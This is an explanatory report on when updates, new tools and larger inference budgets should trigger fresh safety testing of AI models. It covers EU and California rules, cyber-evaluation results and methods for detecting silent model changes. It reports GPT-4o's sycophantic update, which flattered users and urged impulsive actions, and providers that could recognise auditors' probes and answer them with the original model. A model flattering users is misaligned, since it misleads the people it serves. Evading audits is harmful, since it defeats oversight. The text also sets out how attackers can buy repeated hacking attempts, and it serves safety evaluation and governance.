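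Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles. Evaluators would score the old and new versions in four broad areas of cognitive ability and add up the differences. If an update raised one score from 3 to 5 and another from 4 to 5, the distance between the versions would be 2 + 1 = 3. If the next update raised the first score to 6, the distance from the original would grow to 4. A series of small gains in the same direction would eventually add up to a large change, provided that evaluators compared each version with the original.

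They also considered comparing the two versions' answers to individual questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure they describe, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would produce. If expected agreement is 0.60 and the two versions' observed agreement is 0.85, CAPA is 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.63. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

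These methods can give different results. An updated model might answer every easy question as before but solve a group of hard ones for the first time. Its answers would look similar overall, while its capability profile would show a large gain. A model might also change many of its answers without becoming more capable.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the broad profile is unsuitable for detecting a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. This is its main weakness for safety, because a sudden gain in hacking alone might be what a safety team needs to know about. Comparing answers on a set of cybersecurity questions would be more sensitive to that change. A capability profile would also miss a model that had become more willing to help with dangerous requests. The researchers suggest adding a profile of behavioural tendencies, but leave this to future work.

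Full measurement is expensive, so they also propose predicting the change from facts about the modification, such as the type of fine-tuning and the amount of data and computation. Researchers would first need to test how well these facts predict behaviour. The study sets no threshold for either approach, treating the choice as a matter of policy.

### California's "substantially modified version"

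The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses, its types of output and any restrictions on its use. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

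Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law covers. Those kinds include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer can put all this information in a system card.

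The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Client summaries by the law firms Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and McGuireWoods (2025) repeat the phrase when they describe the reporting duty. Smaller developers must also publish reports for substantially modified models, but they do not have to publish a framework, so they must interpret the phrase without a definition of their own.

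Letting large companies write the definition has some advantages. A legislature could hardly have anticipated every new tool or training method, and a company's definition can be more specific than a statute's. The definition also has some legal force once the company publishes it. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

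But the company can choose a definition that few updates will meet. Under Meta's policy, new tools may count as a significant change, while Anthropic's test is whether a model is "significantly more capable". If two companies used these tests to decide when California's duty applied, they could make the same change to similar models and only one might have to publish a report.

California's law also specifies less about testing than the EU code does. Large developers must summarize the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, but the law does not prescribe tests for a modified model. If a developer's framework required only a light test after an update, the developer could comply by summarizing that test.

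The National Law Review notes that the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year and may recommend changes. The statute does not define "substantially modified", so the legislature would have to add a definition rather than revise an existing one.

### An example: adding computer use

Suppose Heron's developer now lets it operate a computer, without changing its weights. Heron receives screenshots and can move the mouse, type and open programs. Assume that Heron is large enough for both laws to apply and is among its developer's most capable models, and that the developer has signed the EU code and has revenue above $500 million.

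In the EU, Heron is still the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue. The code lists computer use as a capability that can be a source of systemic risk, and it suggests a change in affordances as a trigger for a light test. The developer would therefore struggle to justify a framework that ignored the change.

Suppose Heron used to solve 9 of the 40 break-in tasks and now solves 17. The score is still below the warning level of 20, but the gap has shrunk from eleven tasks to three, which may not be enough for the safety margin the code requires. The developer would have strong grounds to believe that its cyber justification had been materially undermined. It would then have to complete a full assessment and update its Model Report before launching the feature in the EU.

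A score of 10 would make the cyber case much less worrying, but it would leave other risks to check. Heron's biology safeguards include a classifier that screens written questions and answers. If Heron can now read instructions in a picture or save its work in a file, the developer needs to check whether the classifier still screens the relevant material. It would also need to check how Heron behaves when it can delete files or send messages, which the original office tasks may not have covered.

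If the developer reasonably concluded that its justification still held, it could launch without updating the report. But because of the change, it could no longer claim at the six-month deadline that Heron's affordances were unchanged. It would then have to update the report unless a more capable model was due within a month or Heron qualified as similarly safe.

The developer could have avoided much of this work by including computer use in the January assessment. The code's standard for realistic testing extends to tools that a company is only considering. If that assessment had covered computer use with the same safeguards and a similar level of access, the later launch would not by itself have undermined it.

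The result would be different if a customer built the computer-use software. The customer would have used no training computation, so the one-third rule would not make it the provider of a new model. Heron's developer would still have to respond if it learned that such software was materially changing how people used the model and had undermined its justification. Because the developer did not make the change, it would have a reasonable time to update its report, rather than having to do so before launch. Pacchiardi and colleagues' behavioural test would not classify the model as altered either, because they treat adding tools and scaffolds as a change to the surrounding system. They leave open whether regulators should take that system into account.

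In California, the outcome depends on whether Heron with computer use is a "substantially modified version" of Heron. It may not be, because the statute mentions modifications when it explains how to count training computation, and its examples are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, neither of which is involved in adding a tool. But the California Legislature defines an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system" with varying autonomy, which could include more than the weights. Computer use would also probably change Heron's intended uses, which a transparency report must include.

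A large developer's published framework should define which changes count as substantial modifications. If the definition includes major new tools, such as computer use, the developer must publish a transparency report no later than the tool's launch, with a summary of any risk assessment it carried out. If the definition includes only new weights, the developer could launch computer use without a new report, and the Attorney General would have to argue that the definition was too narrow for the statute.

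## How much can a model change while keeping the same name?

Customers can see when a developer gives a model a new tool such as computer use. They may not notice when the developer retrains the model, rewrites its instructions or replaces the software that runs it, because the name often stays the same. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests each missed a problem that such a change had caused.

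### How a served model changes

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024 without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates to the models in ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. Teams test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one updated model and evaluate that model for launch.

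Changing the system prompt is much faster than retraining the model. Developers can also change the serving software, which sends each request to a server, runs the weights on a chip and picks each next word. Some cut the cost of running a model through quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely. A developer can also move an alias to a new snapshot, which changes the weights for everyone who uses that alias.

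*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how much nine developers let outsiders see of changes made under the same model name. All nine offered versioned names through their APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model. Only five documented names that customers could use to stay on one snapshot, and only two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in succession over nineteen months.

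Chatbot users can learn less about the model they are using than API customers can. Seven of the nine developers ran a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot it used. Outsiders also generally can't inspect the system prompt or how requests are routed. Even a customer who chooses a fixed snapshot has to trust the developer's label, since Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders confirm that the model in service was the one it had evaluated. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later verify that the version hasn't changed.

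### GPT-4o becomes sycophantic

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

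Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update despite a few testers' unease because the trial users had responded well.

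The company's early explanation was that several changes, which each seemed beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Testing each change separately could not reveal the combined effect. The A/B test was also a poor way to find the problem because it measured users' approval, which a flattering model is good at winning.

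After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes hold a trial with volunteers before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the update it rolled back because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

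The update would probably not have met the company triggers that depend on a gain in capability, since nothing suggests it made GPT-4o more capable. The EU code, published that July, lists a material change in a model's behavioural tendencies as a possible reason for a full assessment. But a developer can apply that rule only if it notices the change, and OpenAI's tests had given the company little reason to look further.

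### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

One version of a model can also be better at something dangerous than another version with the same name. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

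AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved later in training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

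Ten attempts are too few to measure the size of the improvement precisely, but other tests also showed a gap between the two versions. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the later one was well ahead of it.

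AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release. However, the stronger version may not have been an update to a released model. AISI ran its first tests before deployment, and Epoch AI identifies the early version as an internal checkpoint and the stronger one as the version Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If Epoch AI is right, an assessment based only on the early checkpoint would have been out of date on the day of release. A developer's reference version therefore needs to be the exact version it released, or one shown to be no weaker.

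### Changes outside the weights

Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If that explanation is right, a better definition of "material change" would not have prevented the two blamed on employees, because a developer can apply its definition only to changes that go through its release process. Developers therefore also need controls that stop an employee from changing the prompt without anyone else's approval.

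Changes to the software that serves a model can unintentionally affect its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse that August and September. Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

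The second bug occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a few users found Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The third appeared after engineers rewrote the code that picks the next word. They removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been masking another fault that could discard the most probable word.

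Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, Anthropic said in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, that it had identified the causes and acted on each. It published the full explanation five days later, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

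Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing the live system is necessary because testing a laboratory copy would not reveal that customers' requests were going to the wrong servers. Anthropic reported only a loss of quality, but a similar routing error could cause requests to bypass a safety classifier.

### Changed answers and lost ability

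Well before these cases, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which became a standard reference on "drift", the tendency of a service's answers to change over time. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these versions were openly different, so the paper did not uncover a secret change.

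The main objection to this kind of comparison is that it may measure changed behaviour rather than lost capability. Suppose a programming test runs the model's answer exactly as written, and an update makes the model add a sentence of explanation before the code. Every answer will then fail, even though the code is as good as before. Asking for code alone might restore the old score.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same weakness, since a lower hacking score after an update might only mean that the model refuses more often. But a change in behaviour can still justify reassessment, because the earlier risk judgement may have relied on the old behaviour.

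### How outsiders can detect an unannounced change

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt often differ even when nothing has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare collections of answers. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, which can be published weights running on the auditor's own computer. To find out whether a service has changed over time, the auditor can use answers saved from an earlier date. The test then calculates a distance between the two collections:

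distance = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

In the version that worked best, similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12, whereas it would be close to zero if nothing had changed. To test whether chance could explain the 12, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance that large, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

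With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for alterations such as quantisation. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. It could detect fine-tuning even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, which suggests that training for one purpose can change answers on unrelated subjects.

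Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The statistical distance between the answers correlated only moderately with differences in scores on a programming test, so a large distance does not necessarily mean a model has become much better or worse at a task.

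Later methods are cheaper and can detect smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, numbers that some services return to show how likely each next token was. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and compare the average log probabilities at two times. In a test on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method scored 0.92 at distinguishing altered models from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Model equality testing scored 0.67. The new method could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a service every hour would cost 14 cents a year instead of $146.

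They also monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a specific change. Of those the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method requires log probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the working services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned.

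*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For some prompts, though, two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, and both appear when the auditor repeats the request. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so the auditor finds such prompts and later checks whether both tokens still appear. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only text, and the team tried it on 131 services.

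Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a way to detect resellers who advertise one model and supply a cheaper one. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because different models tend to pick different options. An audit takes 250 requests and cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. Detection rates were high when they substituted one of 16 recent models for another. The method may be less sensitive to updates, however, because most are smaller changes than a switch to a different model. A changed system prompt or setting could also cause a false alarm.

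A provider might also recognise an auditor's questions and answer them with the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids recognisable patterns of questions. But the auditor must run an authentic copy of the model, so outsiders can't use the method on models whose weights are secret.

All these methods can show that answers have changed, but they cannot identify the cause. A new chip, a new system prompt and new weights may all produce the same test result. Passing a test also doesn't prove that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that model equality testing covers only the samples it evaluates. This is a serious safety gap, because a developer could loosen a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens without affecting the reply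 to "x" or to a passage from Wikipedia. Auditors who want to investigate further may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

### Should every weight change trigger a light test?

The main argument for testing every new set of weights is that developers can't reliably judge the size of a change in advance. OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle, and in Gao and colleagues' experiment, training on code changed how a model continued encyclopaedia articles. Most company policies require a reassessment only if an update is "material" or "significant". A light test would give the developer some evidence for that decision.

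Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing such words with measurements. Under their scheme, a new dangerous capability or a large enough change in benchmark scores or refusals would require a full reassessment. A smaller shift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require the developer to update its documentation. Changing a component such as the system prompt or a classifier would require disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and acknowledge that developers might train models to do well on the fixed prompts while other behaviour drifts. The scheme also depends on someone measuring each new version.

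The objection to frequent testing is that developers train and compare many versions they never release, and realistic tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens each, can use up to a billion tokens. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a developer runs five independent tests on every update, about 23 per cent of harmless updates will set off at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). Investigating false alarms takes time away from better assessments, much as Anthropic's three-month testing cycle did.

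This is a good reason not to test every internal version for dangerous capabilities, but a weaker reason to skip versions about to reach customers. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, and OpenAI was already running automated tests and user trials on updates before launch. A small set of dangerous-capability and refusal tests would probably have added little to that work. A developer can also begin with short tasks and run the expensive simulations only if the results change.

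The developer could run Heron's March snapshot on the same 40 break-in tasks and 1,000 office tasks, try a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, and compare the results with those of the January version. If Heron now solved 10 break-in tasks instead of 9 and no other results had changed, the developer could reasonably stop there. If it solved 17, or if a jailbreak that had failed in January now worked, the developer would need to look much more closely at the affected part of the January assessment.

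But a light test finds only the problems it measures, and OpenAI's much broader tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. Experienced testers should therefore be able to trigger a deeper assessment when a model seems wrong to them, even if its scores are good.

A rule limited to weights would also have missed the Grok and Claude cases. A rewritten system prompt can change a model's behaviour enough to justify a light test of its own. Repeating that test after every server adjustment would be impractical, but developers could check for changes with the cheap detection methods that outsiders use. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers build log-probability tracking into their own monitoring. A developer can see all the log probabilities and knows when it meant to change something, so it could investigate any alarm that didn't coincide with a planned change.

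## Can a model become more dangerous when only its inference settings change?

Log-probability tracking would miss one change that matters for safety, which is letting a model compute for longer on each task without changing its weights. The effect can be large in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks that frontier models can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled human would need. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

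### Ways to spend more computation

The simplest change is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, which many developers offer as an effort setting. For tasks with many steps, testers usually set a token budget, a cap on all the text the model reads and writes during one attempt. A larger budget lets the model explore more, check its work and recover from mistakes, as long as the surrounding software can condense its earlier work when the text grows too long.

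A user can also pay for more attempts at a task. They can repeat it many times and keep any result that passes a check, or run several copies of the model at once and have a program choose the best answer or divide the work between them. GPT-5.5 Pro works roughly like this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel computation.

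### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, because the chance that it fails every time is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With 35 attempts, its chance of at least one success is already slightly better than even.

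A small test can easily miss a capability. By the same formula, if the evaluators make only ten attempts, this model will fail all of them about 82 per cent of the time. A score of zero out of ten is therefore weak evidence about what someone will achieve with 100 attempts.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 2 per cent is an average over 50 tasks, and the model always solves one of them and never solves the other 49. After 100 attempts at each task, it will still have solved only 2 per cent of the tasks. Attempts at a single task can also fail for the same reason, for example if the model misreads the instructions the same way each time.

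Extra attempts also use computation that could have made one attempt longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised average success from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it raised average success only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

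The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a success. Hackers often can, because an exploit either gives them access to the machine or doesn't. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may have 100 sets of instructions, two of them correct, and no way to tell which two without months of laboratory work.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of letting models submit answers repeatedly within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 when they did not. Even the lower figure is generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even one the model later abandoned.

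Failed attempts use compute, and they also carry the risk that a company will notice the first few failed break-ins and fix the vulnerability. OpenAI gives this as one reason to measure how consistently a model succeeds. But an attacker who has a copy of the target's software can practise on it as often as money allows before attacking the real system.

### How cyber scores rise with the token budget

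AISI published its first detailed results in March 2026, together with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skills. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, earlier models usually stopped improving after a modest token budget, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from failures. Models released since November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

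Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI warned that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. These figures are hypothetical but reasonable. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would have to add between five and six points.

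Long attacks showed a similar pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, partly on the 32-step simulated attack that AISI later used to test Claude Mythos Preview. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

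However, better models improved results more than larger token budgets did. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. In a second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps and no run completed more than three.

A test with a small token budget can miss a model's ability to complete an entire attack. No model that AISI tested finished the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. GPT-5.5 finished it in one of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million, and OpenAI's system card reports that AISI saw performance still rising at that limit.

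McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, then checked whether the curves on seven benchmarks had flattened. They counted a curve as still rising if its slope at the end of the test was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Models | Largest budget per attempt | Still rising at that budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 short hacking tasks | 10 | 50 million tokens | All ten |
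| 32-step network attack | 5 | 100 million | Three of five |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 6 | 10 million | All six |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 6 | 10 million | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6 | 5 million | One without feedback, two with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 6 | 30 million | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 6 | 10 million | None |

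A score counts as "still rising" if it gains at least one point per tenfold increase in token budget, so the label may mean very little extra danger. Every model met this threshold on TerminalBench, yet raising the budget from about 7.3 million tokens, the largest in common use, to 10 million added only 1.3 points on average. FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, although that result is based on twelve problems. HealthBench scores barely changed even when the budget grew several hundredfold.

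AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a longer reasoning mode is a stronger reason to repeat the cyber tests than to repeat a biology study whose result depends on laboratory work. Longer reasoning could still make a model better at helping with a biological weapon, an ability that none of the seven benchmarks measures.

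### When a flat curve is misleading

The curves for two models flattened on the 32-step attack, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, while the newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps and had little room to improve. A developer who saw only the flat curves could misinterpret either one.

A curve can also flatten because the model gives up. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) followed a DeepSeek model through very long attempts to exploit software flaws. In one setup, the average gain per hundred turns fell from 1.32 early in the attempt to 0.10 after turn 1,500. Over the same period, the share of responses in which the model tried to stop rose from 1.3 to 12.6 per cent. In about three-quarters of the runs, the model wrote in its notes at some point that the task was impossible. With a different way of condensing its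 earlier work, the same model kept making progress late in the run and spent less on average, so the software around the model partly caused the early plateau.

There is also evidence that the gains from larger budgets are limited. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best always adds 400 points on this scale, because the larger batch is ten times as likely as the smaller one to contain the best solution. The agents kept improving throughout the range, but at the largest budgets all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase. At that stage, an attacker who could recognise the best result might do better by starting new runs than by continuing one.

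### Which new modes received their own tests?

Google ran a full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) cites "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models Google had already tested as the reason. Deep Think scored 34.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, compared with 21.6 per cent for 2.5 Pro.

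The new tests led Google to add safeguards as a precaution. Deep Think's knowledge of some stages of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had reached the company's early-warning level, and Google could not yet tell whether the model had reached the capability threshold itself. Google had changed more than the settings, though. It had also given Deep Think further reinforcement learning and a collection of high-quality mathematical solutions, and the card does not separate their effects from those of parallel reasoning.

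Users cannot easily tell whether a menu option gives them new weights, more computation or both. For example, Google later offered Gemini 3 Deep Think as an option that subscribers switch on after choosing Gemini 3 Pro from a menu.

OpenAI has usually relied on its tests of the standard model. When it released o3-pro, it referred readers to the system card for o3 because the underlying model was the same. It made a partial exception for GPT-5, whose reasoning version was close to the High threshold in biology, by also running its biological tests on the Pro setting.

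GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026 without published safety tests of its own, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post by Parv Mahajan and a colleague. They had become suspicious of the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro when they accidentally ran it instead of the standard model on a set of biology tasks, at a cost of $6,000, and got much better results. They first treated Pro as a separate model, then corrected the post to say it was probably the same model with extra computation. OpenAI may have tested these versions without publishing the results.

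A commenter on the post described what is probably OpenAI's reasoning. If the standard model is safe even when a malicious user builds software around it, then OpenAI's own software around the same model should be safe too. This is a good argument if the original tests gave the imagined attacker at least as much computation as Pro uses, but tests that used less did not cover Pro. Outsiders also can't reproduce Pro exactly, because OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning from them.

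OpenAI explained its approach more fully with GPT-5.5. It generally treated the standard model's results as good evidence about Pro, but tested Pro separately where it thought the Pro setting could materially affect the risk. The card reports that GPT-5.5 fell short of the 80 per cent expert baseline on a test of the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, while Pro exceeded it with 81.67 per cent.

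On a group of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.4 scored 30.97 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26. The new weights in GPT-5.5 added 1.35 points, and the new inference setting in Pro added another 6.94, about five times as much. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate further only if scores jumped by 30 points, and neither change came close. Pro did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a difficult protein-binding test, scoring zero compared with 0.4 per cent.

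These differences had little practical effect because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards. They would matter much more for a model that was released only because it fell just below the threshold.

### How a tested budget goes out of date

A developer can easily write a reassessment trigger based on its own inference settings. For example, a developer that tested a model with up to 20 million tokens per task should run a light test before allowing 100 million. The same rule can apply to a new mode, such as "pro" or "max", and would fill a gap in the company policies compared earlier.

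A limit on one request does not necessarily limit an attacker, who can save the model's work and start another request. The number of attempts the attacker can afford is often a more important constraint, and it depends on price. Suppose a model succeeds at a serious attack once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt costs $10, and an attacker has $1,000. The attacker can make 100 attempts, which give a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $1, the attacker can make 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to 63 per cent, even though the model's weights and settings have not changed.

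The company that hosts a closed model sets its price, so it could run a light test whenever it cuts the price sharply. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because anyone can later run the model on cheaper hardware. The developer would have to account for falling costs in the original assessment.

Token counts alone don't track what an attack costs, because some models waste fewer tokens than others. Irregular found that each success on a set of long hacking scenarios cost 2.7 times less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another substantial fall in cost between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, assuming both models cost the same per token. These are comparisons between models, but a better harness could also let an existing model do more for the same money.

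Hosted models have some protection against this kind of misuse because an account that runs thousands of attempts is easier to spot than one that asks a few questions. OpenAI added protections for GPT-5.5 against large-scale automated searches for software flaws. A developer that relies on such protections needs to test them against an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts.

### Testing at the largest budget an attacker could afford

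One response is to set the test budget by what a realistic attacker could pay. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) offers a practical method. It gave security agents a monetary budget without telling them the amount, and recorded how much they had spent when each success occurred. From a single set of high-budget runs, evaluators can then see how the model would have performed at every smaller budget.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve for a similar reason. The expensive end indicates what a well-funded group could do, and the cheap end indicates how many other people could do it. The threshold being tested should determine which part of the curve matters most. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices, so testing for it with a budget that only a government could afford would be a poor choice.

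Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and rises again as more money goes to hopeless runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for an evaluator who wants to save money. It is less suitable for estimating the worst case, because an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to spend far more.

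Large token budgets cost only a modest amount for short tasks, though cost is the main objection to them. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, a small expense for a company releasing a frontier model. Testing every combination of version, mode and tool would cost much more.

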